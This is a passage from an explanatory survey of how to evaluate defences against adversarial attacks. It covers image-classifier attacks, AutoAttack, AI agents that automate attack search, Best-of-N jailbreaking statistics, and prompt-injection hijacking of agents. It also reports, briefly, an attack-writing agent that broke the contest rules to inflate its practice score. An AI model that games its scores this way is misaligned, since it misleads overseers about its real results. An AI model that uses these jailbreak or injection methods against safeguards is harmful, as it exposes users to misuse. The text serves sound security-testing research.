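where *x′* is the altered picture. If the cat has a lead of 8, the altered dog should end up with a lead of about 8 as well. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected only 17% of the altered pictures. A more expensive version of the defence, with ten kinds of noise, detected 10%.

The first attack didn't account for the noise, so it was revised to match the cat's scores on average across many random draws. The new attack also fooled the classifier every time. The defence detected none of the altered pictures, though it rejected some ordinary ones by mistake.

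### When to stop

A tester who has reduced a defence's accuracy from 30% to 11% still has to decide whether to look for a stronger attack. The guidelines that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published in 2019 include a checklist that helps with this decision. Testers should increase the number of attack steps until more make no difference, repeat the attack from several random starting points, and average over any randomness in the defence. They should also try an attack that doesn't use gradients, and plot accuracy against the size of the permitted change to check that it eventually falls to the level of guessing. An attack designed for the defence should reduce accuracy more than a generic one. Designers should also release their code and trained models so that others can repeat the test.

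Tramèr and colleagues ran some of these checks on the defence with ten detectors. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starting points reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple, and nothing in it was likely to mask the gradient. They thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce the accuracy much further, but acknowledged that they could not be certain without a proof.

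### Planting a weakness

These checks can reveal that an attack is behaving oddly, but they don't measure how often it misses an adversarial example. To measure that, a tester needs a classifier that is guaranteed to have one. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) worked out how to build such a classifier from the defence under test.

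A standard image network has many layers. The earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer adds these up with different weights to get a score for each label. Zimmermann and colleagues keep everything except the last layer, so the attack still faces any rounding, noise or other obstacle in the earlier layers. For each test picture, they train a new last layer with only two labels, which I'll call "near" and "far".

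The tester creates training examples for the classifier's new layer by altering the picture at random. The original and versions altered by much less than the permitted limit are labelled "near", and versions altered by exactly the limit are labelled "far". If the new layer learns to label every example correctly, the classifier must have a weakness, because at least one permitted alteration changes its answer from "near" to "far" and is therefore an adversarial example. If the layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the tester skips the picture.

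The tester then runs the attack from the original evaluation on the new classifier. The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack finds an adversarial example. As a control, the tester also tries random alterations, about as many as the number of queries the attack made. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted weakness was too easy to find.

A planted weakness can also be so hard to find that even a good attack might miss it. Training the last layer on more "near" examples makes the test harder, and planting more "far" ones makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack finds nearly every planted weakness. An attack passes only if it gets a nearly perfect score on some version and does much better than random guessing on that version.

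Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, with 95% as the pass mark, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two after the test made them suspicious.

On one of these two defences, the designers' attack found only 4% of the planted weaknesses. Suppose real adversarial examples are as hard to find as planted ones, and there is a 10% probability that a picture has none. A failed attack on that picture raises the probability only to 10.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues found that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing while the attack ran in the designers' code. They held the statistics constant and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, and the attack then found every planted weakness. It also reduced the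 real defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

The other defence was a detector. The planted adversarial examples must also get past it, so the tester keeps only "far" examples that the detector accepts. But a detector made for one task may reject almost nothing in this new one, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector *does* reject. An attack that passes both tests must take the detector into account. The designers' attack scored 26% on the original test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%. It matched the features of an ordinary picture, much as Tramèr and colleagues had matched scores.

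Two poor evaluations passed the test. In one, the designers had set the attack to move each picture away from the network's label instead of the correct one. If the network had already got a picture wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this mistake, because the new classifier always labels the original picture correctly. In the other, random guessing found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

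A good evaluation must therefore pass the test, but passing doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is good. Failing doesn't prove that the defence can be broken. An attack can also fail the test and still break the real defence, as four of the later, stronger attacks did. Those four missed some of the planted weaknesses, so even better attacks on the same defences may exist.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake, without showing that the theorem is false, but critics of a defence usually have to produce a working attack before anyone takes them seriously. The planted-weakness test lets critics show that the designers' evidence is poor without first finding a better attack. The test as published mainly suits networks with an ordinary last layer, so designers of other kinds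 of defence would need to build their own version.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tried to make testing depend less on individual judgement. They had noticed that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with poor tests, partly because they had to choose settings such as the step size by hand. The four attacks in their AutoAttack use the same settings for every defence.

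Two of the attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent. They start with large steps to explore the permitted range. At set points, they check whether at least 75% of recent steps raised the loss and whether the best result has improved. If progress has stalled, they return to the best version of the picture so far and halve the step size.

One of these two attacks uses the ordinary loss, which can give a gradient of zero when a network is very confident. The other uses a new loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

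$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here *c* is the correct label's score, *w* is the best score among the wrong labels, and *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>3</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is (7 − 10)/(10 − 4), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so a designer can't hide the gradient by making the network more confident. The loss becomes positive when a wrong label outscores the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

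The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, rather than the change that gives the highest loss within a fixed limit. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes, checks the scores, and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries per picture. AutoAttack counts the defence as fooled on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

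The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR10 classifiers under each attack. The first is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The second uses k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, with the stated aim of making the gradient useless. The third is a network Pang and colleagues published in 2020.

| Classifier | No attack | Ordinary loss | DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Designers' figure |
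|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues' network | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

FAB was useless against k-Winners-Take-All but made the third network misclassify every picture. A tester who used only the ordinary loss would have measured that network's accuracy as 89.48%. Adversarial training gave similar results under all three gradient attacks, as expected of a defence that doesn't mask its gradient.

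Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases, and more than 30 in eight of those. In the exception, the designers had restarted their own attack 180 times, and the two results differed by 0.03 points. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised classifiers with a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness, and all nine had lower accuracy than reported.

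Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues did far better than AutoAttack against the k-Winners-Take-All defence. Their plots showed that the loss near a picture stayed flat and then jumped, so the gradient at any one point was a poor guide to the surrounding area. At each step, they therefore estimated the average gradient from 20,000 random variations of the picture. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%, whereas AutoAttack left it at 18.50% under slightly different settings.

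### Where a fixed attack falls short

When everybody uses the same attack, a defence can do well by including an obstacle that this attack handles badly. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence proposed in 2024, held up well against AutoAttack. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise to them, and feeds them all to one network. It takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network and combines these with a rule called CrossMax. The rule adjusts the layers' scores so that no single layer or label can dominate, then gives each label its third-highest adjusted score.

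The designers had another argument for robustness. When they altered a blank image without limit to make the network classify it as a cat, the result had cat-like features. This often happens with robust networks but usually not with undefended ones.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran the planted-weakness test on the designers' evaluation, which found only 60% of the weaknesses. They also plotted the loss around a picture and found many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random choices constant.

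They then built an attack from known parts and tried it on 100 pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Without an attack, the defended network was right 64.1% of the time, and AutoAttack reduced this to 47.9%. Projected gradient descent with 500 steps reduced it to 34.6%, probably because so many steps partly averaged out the randomness. Next, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made adversarial examples for that easier network, and tried them on the real defence. Accuracy fell to 22.2%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws brought it to 19.5%, and more steps, more draws and a different loss brought it to 13.8%. With the better result from two versions of the attack on each picture, it was 13.6%. (These figures come from a corrected version of the study, after one of the defence's designers found a bug in the first.)

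Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 52% for AutoAttack and over 85% for their own attack. Both figures include the roughly 36% of pictures that the network got wrong without any attack. Of the other 64 or so in every 100, AutoAttack fooled the network on about 16 and the new attack on about 50. AutoAttack therefore missed about two-thirds of the errors that the new attack could cause, a larger gap than the two success rates suggest.

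The cat-like pictures were also poor evidence of robustness. Many robust networks produce such pictures, but networks that aren't robust can produce them too. Tramèr and colleagues had already seen this with ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, but four years later people again took such pictures as a sign of robustness.

### Can a program adapt the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and someone had to work out what was different about each design. In 2020 a program could run an attack but couldn't read a paper and form a hypothesis about it. Agents based on language models can at least try to do this.

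Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well AI agents could break defences against adversarial examples. They searched more than 600,000 research papers for such defences and found 211 suitable ones with published code. They got the code running for only 46 papers, which gave them 51 defences to attack. They added 24 defences from a course for students, rewritten to be short and clear. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return the pictures with changes that stay within the permitted limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of what it was before the attack.

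The best agent on the researchers' own code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). It broke 54% of the student exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences (17% elsewhere in the paper). A tester who saw only the exercise results would have picked the agent that was worse on real code and greatly overestimated how well it would do there.

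Carlini and colleagues also recorded where the agents got stuck. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to accept a picture and return scores in a usable form. It obtained a gradient for 22, and got a one-step attack to work on 13 and a many-step attack to work on 11. In one case it made up a gradient for an operation that had none by returning the sum of the pixel values, which doesn't help find an adversarial example. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

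An agent that can't run the code will fail equally often against strong and weak defences, so its failures are not evidence of how robust a defence is. The success rate is also out of date, because agents have become much better at programming.

*Claudini* (2026) used newer agents for a narrower task. They attacked language models by searching for a short string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen output when added to a prompt. The agents, most of which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 published algorithms for this search. Each agent then proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, and used the result to plan the next attempt. In the main experiments, each agent repeated this cycle about 100 times.

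The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others. The best earlier method got 47.5% of these past the safeguard, compared with 80% for the agent's best algorithm and 75% for the best from a second, independent run.

The second target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions. The agents had developed these algorithms on three unrelated models, where the task was to make the models produce random strings. The best new algorithms made MetaSecAlign produce a fixed word in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% of them, even after a program had tuned its settings. Nasr and colleagues had already broken MetaSecAlign with a different search, but the new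 algorithms' success on a model that the agents had never attacked suggests that these algorithms were better at searching in general.

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings, and the agents rarely had a new idea. They also depended on the collection of earlier methods. On one model, an agent that started with all 33 reached a loss of 0.12 (lower is better), while the same kind of agent with one method and internet access reached 2.12. People still had to watch the agents. When one ran out of real improvements, it used a longer string than the rules allowed and started each search from its previous best answer. This improved its score on the request it was practising on, but not on the others.

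*Claudini* argues that every new defence should withstand this kind of search before anyone believes it is robust. This would be a higher standard than AutoAttack, because an agent can change its algorithm when an attack fails. The search uses the model's gradients, so it needs white-box access. Designers testing their own defence have that access, but outsiders can't run the search on a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The search also needs a large library of earlier attacks, which exists for this kind of language-model attack but may not exist for a new kind of defence.

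A more important limit is that people chose the objective. The agents found better ways to make a model produce a particular output, but they didn't have to work out which output or internal signal to aim for. Against *The Odds Are Odd*, a better search with the usual objective would only have made the classifier more confident in the wrong label, which is what the defence detects. Tramèr and colleagues broke it by choosing a different objective. *Claudini* therefore shows that agents can now automate much of the search. The evidence that they can find the right objective for an unfamiliar defence is weaker and mostly comes from the 11 defences in *AutoAdvExBench*.

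Agents that write attacks in plain language, like those Kurakin and colleagues tested, don't need gradients. Kurakin and colleagues could compare their agents' results with those of a contest for human attackers, but the designer of a new defence usually has no such comparison. If an automated search finds nothing, the designer can plant a weakness in the defence and run the search again to see whether it finds the planted weakness.

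## How much effort must fail before the failure means something?

Suppose a developer reports that red-teamers got past a chatbot's safeguards on 2% of harmful requests. The red-teamers may have sent each request once, or spent a month on each with full access to the model. The 2% figure would be much stronger evidence for the safeguards in the second case, so readers can't interpret it without knowing how much effort the red-teamers made and what access they had.

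### The parts of a budget

Part of the effort in an attack is computation on the attacker's own machines. In the tests that *Claudini* reports, every attack on OpenAI's safeguard model was limited to the same 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, so no algorithm could do better just by running longer.

Queries are the inputs an attacker sends to the defended system, whose owner can count, charge for or block them. An attempt is a try at the attacker's real goal against a particular target, such as one harmful request or one user's assistant. Preparing an attempt may take thousands of queries if the attacker refines the input on the defended system, or none if they practise on another model.

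The budget also includes the hours people spend and the feedback they get from each failure. An attacker may see a numerical score, the system's full reply, only a refusal, or nothing. These resources can partly replace one another. For example, a skilled person may succeed in five attempts where a random search needs 5,000.

Even the ranking of two attacks can depend on how many attempts are allowed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack called ADV-LLM with simple random changes to the text, both against GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with one attempt per request, but the random changes did better with 15. Testers who allowed only one attempt would therefore misjudge which attack is the greater threat from someone who can make 15.

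### Repeating an attempt

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds against a given target. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. For any small chance of success per attempt, *p*, the chance of at least one success reaches about 63% after 1/*p* attempts. If a defence lowers *p* from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

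*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple attack that needs only black-box access to the model. A program randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, leaving it readable, and sends it to the model. A judge checks whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, the program tries again with new random changes, until an attempt succeeds or it reaches *N* attempts. It doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later changes.

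The researchers tested the attack on 159 harmful requests and reviewed the apparent successes by hand. When they sent each request once in its ordinary form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts per request and on 78% within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused every request in its ordinary form, but the attack succeeded on 50% within 10,000 attempts. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% within 10,000 attempts, and a run with 100 attempts per request succeeded on half and cost $9. Newer models have replaced all three, but the experiment showed that trying each request only once can reveal little.

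### Easy targets and hard ones

The formula describes one target and gives badly wrong predictions if a tester applies it to an average over many. If all the requests were equally hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 41% after 100 attempts would correspond to a *p* of about 0.5%. The formula would then predict over 99% after 1,000 attempts and practically 100% after 10,000, where Hughes and colleagues measured 78%.

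Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference using the same data. For each individual request, the failure rate fell exponentially, as expected from the formula. But *p* varied enormously between requests, and attempts on the few with a tiny *p* still failed long after attempts on the others had succeeded.

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success (*p*) for half the requests and a 0.01% chance for the other half. After 100 attempts on each request, the attacker has broken nearly all of the first half and 1% of the second, or about 50% overall. The next 900 attempts raise this only to 55%, but a total of 10,000 raises it to 82%. Someone who saw only the results at 100 and 1,000 attempts might conclude that more attempts would add little.

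With a wide spread of difficulties, the average often follows something close to a power law. Hughes and colleagues fitted

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model. When the success rate is high, the left side is nearly equal to the failure rate, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failures by about the same number. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears when the density of requests near *p* = 0 itself follows a power law. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests. The attack broke every one within its budget, and the failure rate fell faster than a power law.

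Testers would like to use this regularity to predict the results of larger tests than they can run. Hughes and colleagues used 1,000 attempts per request to forecast the text attack's success rate at 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

Feng and colleagues need less data. They record how often *n* attempts succeed on each request, then estimate the spread of *p* by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. One number from that fit, α, describes how many very hard requests there are, and they predict

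$$\text{success at } N \approx 1-(1-\text{success at } n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if 60% of requests get past the defence within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the share still blocked should shrink from 40% to about 16% after 1,000 attempts and 6% after 10,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

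Biroli (2026) disputes the clean power law in *Escaping Alignment*. In his model, the exponent grows slowly as attempts accumulate, so failures fall faster than a straight extrapolation would predict. That would fit the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues that came out too low. Biroli used 100 or fewer attempts to predict results at 10,000, but only on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly by adding noise inside the model instead of changing the text.

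All these methods forecast more of the same attack. None of them can predict what a different attack would do.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but many attempts in published tests are nearly copies of each other. Hughes and colleagues found almost no gain from sending the same request 500 times to a chatbot that always gives its most probable reply. When replies were somewhat random, repetition helped, but varying the request helped much more. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied attempts succeeded 3.5 times as often as 500 identical ones.

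*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In the paper's main experiments, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. If the ratio were 0.05, 1,000 attempts would have produced only 50 different replies, and the tester should not report them as 1,000 separate failures. A high ratio does not guarantee that the replies differ in substance, since a model can word the same refusal in many ways.

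Some attempts are also more likely to succeed than others. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked about 20% of the time, though most variations of the same request had failed. An attacker with a limited number of attempts can therefore either try new variations or collect several replies to each one, in case a promising variation failed by bad luck. Hughes and colleagues saw no advantage in collecting several replies, but Biroli found that a mixture of the two can be more efficient.

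In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test repeated attacks on an agent that ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks planted instructions telling the agent to do one of five harmful things, such as running a malicious program or emailing a user's files to a stranger. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

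If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success in every case, fewer than one case in a billion would have survived 25 attempts. About a fifth survived, so the cases must have differed greatly in how hard they were to break. The average also didn't account for how much harm each attack would do. Stealing and deleting a user's files had a low success rate but would do far more harm than sending an innocuous email.

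Changing the attack made more difference than repeating it. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the users' tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest earlier one.

### Attempts that learn

Attackers who see what went wrong can improve their next attempt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured this in 21 scenarios in which one language model has a job to do and another tries to make it misbehave, for example by getting it to accept a poor research paper or reveal a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in every pairing, with five contests per scenario and pairing, for a total of 945.

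The attacker had up to 15 rounds. After each round, it saw the defender's reply and the score, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The table gives the share of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
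| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The attackers won 11.4% of the contests over 15 rounds, whereas 15 independent attempts at the first round's success rate would have won less than 5%. They improved quickly, from winning 0.3% of the contests in the first round to about 1.7% of the remaining contests per round in the second and third. From the eleventh round on they won about 0.5% per round, probably because the easier contests were over. The total was still rising when the test stopped, and Jain and colleagues had chosen 15 rounds only to limit the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 looked weaker than GPT-5.4 after ten rounds and stronger after 15, though the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

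In a separate experiment on three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues kept the 15 attempts but removed the attacker's memory of earlier attempts and their results. Attackers with that memory won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable because the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired. The sample is small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. Both groups had the same number of attempts, so a report that measured effort only by that number would have left out the memory that decided the result.

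### No success in 3,000 trials

Testers who never succeed can still put a limit on *p*. Suppose they make *n* independent trials, each drawn at random from the same source, and all of them fail. If *p* were large, such a clean run would be unlikely. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

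Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

An attacker who can make many attempts is likely to succeed even if the chance of success per attempt, *p*, is only 0.1%. At that rate, the probability of at least one success is 95% in 3,000 attempts and 99.995% in 10,000. The true *p* may be much lower, or zero, but a clean run of 3,000 attempts doesn't show that.

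The limit is also an average over everything in the test. If the 3,000 trials cover 100 harmful requests, each request gets only 30, and the upper limit for any one of them is about 10%. The attackers without memory lost all 36 contests, which gives a similar limit. Jain and colleagues put it at 9.64%, using a slightly more cautious formula than the rule of three.

More seriously, the rule applies only to further trials from the same source. If all 3,000 prompts came from one program that varies a few English templates, the limit doesn't apply to an attacker who writes in another language or uses a different program. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from test queries to the much larger number that a model will receive in use, and its forecasts depend on the test queries resembling the later ones. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers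 have a reason to send something else. The paper mentions an alternative, which is to search directly for inputs that cause the rare behaviour.

Even without an attacker, demonstrating very high reliability this way would take too long. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. A common target for the most critical functions of an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would have to observe three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. If a failure occurs and the engineers fix it, they strictly have to start again, because the program has changed.

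Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that, to an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a defence that has withstood *n* attempts by testers would have about an even chance of withstanding another *n*, provided that later attackers behave like the testers.

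### Expert hours

Counting attempts is a poor way to measure a skilled person's effort, because they may spend a day on one idea and ten minutes testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead records how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), red-teamers took 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in the later of two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests.

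AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so recording only whether each model was broken would have made the two look the same. The hours it took to find the jailbreaks show that one model was much harder to break. A short test could easily have misled, because red-teamers who stopped after an hour would probably have reported no jailbreak for the stronger model.

The comparison covers one pair of models and one kind of misuse, and AISI says that progress varies between developers and categories of request. The time also depends on who is searching and what they already know. The hours measure only how long the first success took. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker can copy it in seconds, until the developer finds out and blocks it.

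### Unlimited budgets and real attackers

Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not artificially limit how much computation an attacker can use. They accept that much practical security depends on attackers having limited computation. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try every 128-bit encryption key, and no realistic budget would make that search practical. But they object to calling a defence secure in this sense just because an attack on it takes 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors, which anyone with the money can rent.

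Such a margin also shrinks over time. Hardware gets cheaper, and a better search algorithm can do more with the same computation, as *Claudini* found. A designer who dismisses an attack because it needs too much computation is assuming that nobody will find one that needs less.

The reply is that real attackers have limits too, and that a defence can be worth having because it makes attacks take more effort. A thief who needs 10,000 attempts to steal $50 will probably do something else. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers, and CAISI limits its warning about repeated attempts to attackers who can make them without significant cost.

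Detection can matter even more than cost. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. Let *d* be the second probability. The attacker succeeds before losing the account with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d} = \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

Without detection, the same attacker could keep trying until an attempt worked. Jain and colleagues found a related effect when they let defenders remember earlier rounds. Across three scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker won 31 of 54 contests against defenders without memory and 17 of 54 against defenders with it. When the attacker's instructions also accounted for the defender's memory, it won only 8.

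But attackers can avoid these limits. With ten accounts, the attacker in the example has about a 62% chance of succeeding. Someone sending prompt injections may not need to target anyone twice, because one email to each of 10,000 users would hijack about 100 assistants at a 1% success rate. And if the developer has published the model's parameters, nobody is monitoring the attempts.

Attackers can also practise where the defender cannot see them. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The inputs worked in 67% of trials against the same defender and in only 12% against other defenders, though the second rate depended heavily on the pairing. Inputs that had worked against GPT-5.4 also worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but inputs that had worked against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security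 from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern in a contest with more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, where attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too. A defender who allows three attempts per account may therefore face an attacker who has already refined the attack over thousands of attempts elsewhere.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if designers state which claim they are making. A designer who says that no permitted attack can succeed has to accept any successful attack within the threat model as a counterexample, however much effort it took. One who says that an attack will take at least 20 expert hours, or that the system will detect an attacker within ten attempts, has made a narrower claim that testers can check. If the claim relies on detection, the monitoring is part of the defence, and testers have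 to attack it too.

### Reading the curve

A curve of success against effort is useful to readers with different questions. In Jain and colleagues' results, the attack success rate was 3.7% after three rounds and 11.4% after 15, and it was still rising. Readers who expect the system to block an attacker after three rounds can use the first figure, and those who expect more persistence can use the second. Those who want to know whether any attack works can see that the curve had not levelled off. A single success rate would give them only one of these facts. The curve also needs a label describing the rest of the attacker's budget, especially feedback, because 15 attempts with feedback and 15 without gave very different results.

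An attack's success curve can level off because of how the experiment counts successes, even when further attempts might still succeed. In the Best-of-N experiments, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large numbers of attempts. The program stopped working on a request whenever the automatic judge reported a success. When people later rejected some of these successes, the requests counted as failures, though the program had never used their remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues warn that the levelling off wrongly suggests a limit to the attack.

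In other cases the search has stalled. In the *Claudini* experiments, the lowest loss reached by automatically tuning 25 older algorithms was 1.41, but one of the AI agent's algorithms reached a loss ten times lower with the same computation per attack. A tester who had seen only the older algorithms could have wrongly concluded that no attack on the model would do better.

The Best-of-N attack succeeded on 52% of harmful requests against the Circuit Breakers defence after 10,000 attempts at each, but the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues later reached 100%. The tests differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, 10,000 failures on a request were poor evidence that the defence would hold for that request, because Best-of-N doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones.

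Testers who see a flat curve should therefore change the search before they extend it. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs when they pooled three attacking models as when they used only the best one. Pooling took three times as many contests, so some of the gain may have come from the extra effort. If every new search levels off at the same point, the testers have better evidence, particularly if the same searches can find weaknesses the testers planted in the defence.

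## Can a reported break be wrong?

One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness only if the attack really succeeded and the threat model permits it. Testers sometimes get one of these wrong. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the defence is robust, and *b* the probability that the test misses a working attack on a breakable defence. Let *f* be the probability that testers who have found no working attack report one anyway. By Bayes' theorem,

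$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{break reported}) = \frac{p f}{p f + (1-p)\,(1-b+bf)}$$

If testers never report a false break, a reported break rules out robustness. But they may sometimes report a break when they have not found a real one, with probability *f*. If the prior probability of robustness (*p*) is 10%, the chance that testers find no real break in a broken defence (*b*) is 0.9, and *f* is 0.3, a reported break lowers the probability of robustness only from 10% to about 8%. If the testers check their apparent breaks and so reduce *f* to 0.01, the same report lowers the probability to 1%.

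### Attacks outside the threat model

Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who attacks a defence to keep to the threat model its designers stated. A picture altered by more than the designers' limit doesn't break the defence, even if the change is small by some other measure.

But real attackers don't have to respect that limit, so some researchers have deliberately tested defences against attacks outside their threat models to learn how useful the defences would be in practice. Carlini and colleagues also advise designers who propose a general defence to test it against other changes, such as rotating or shifting the picture.

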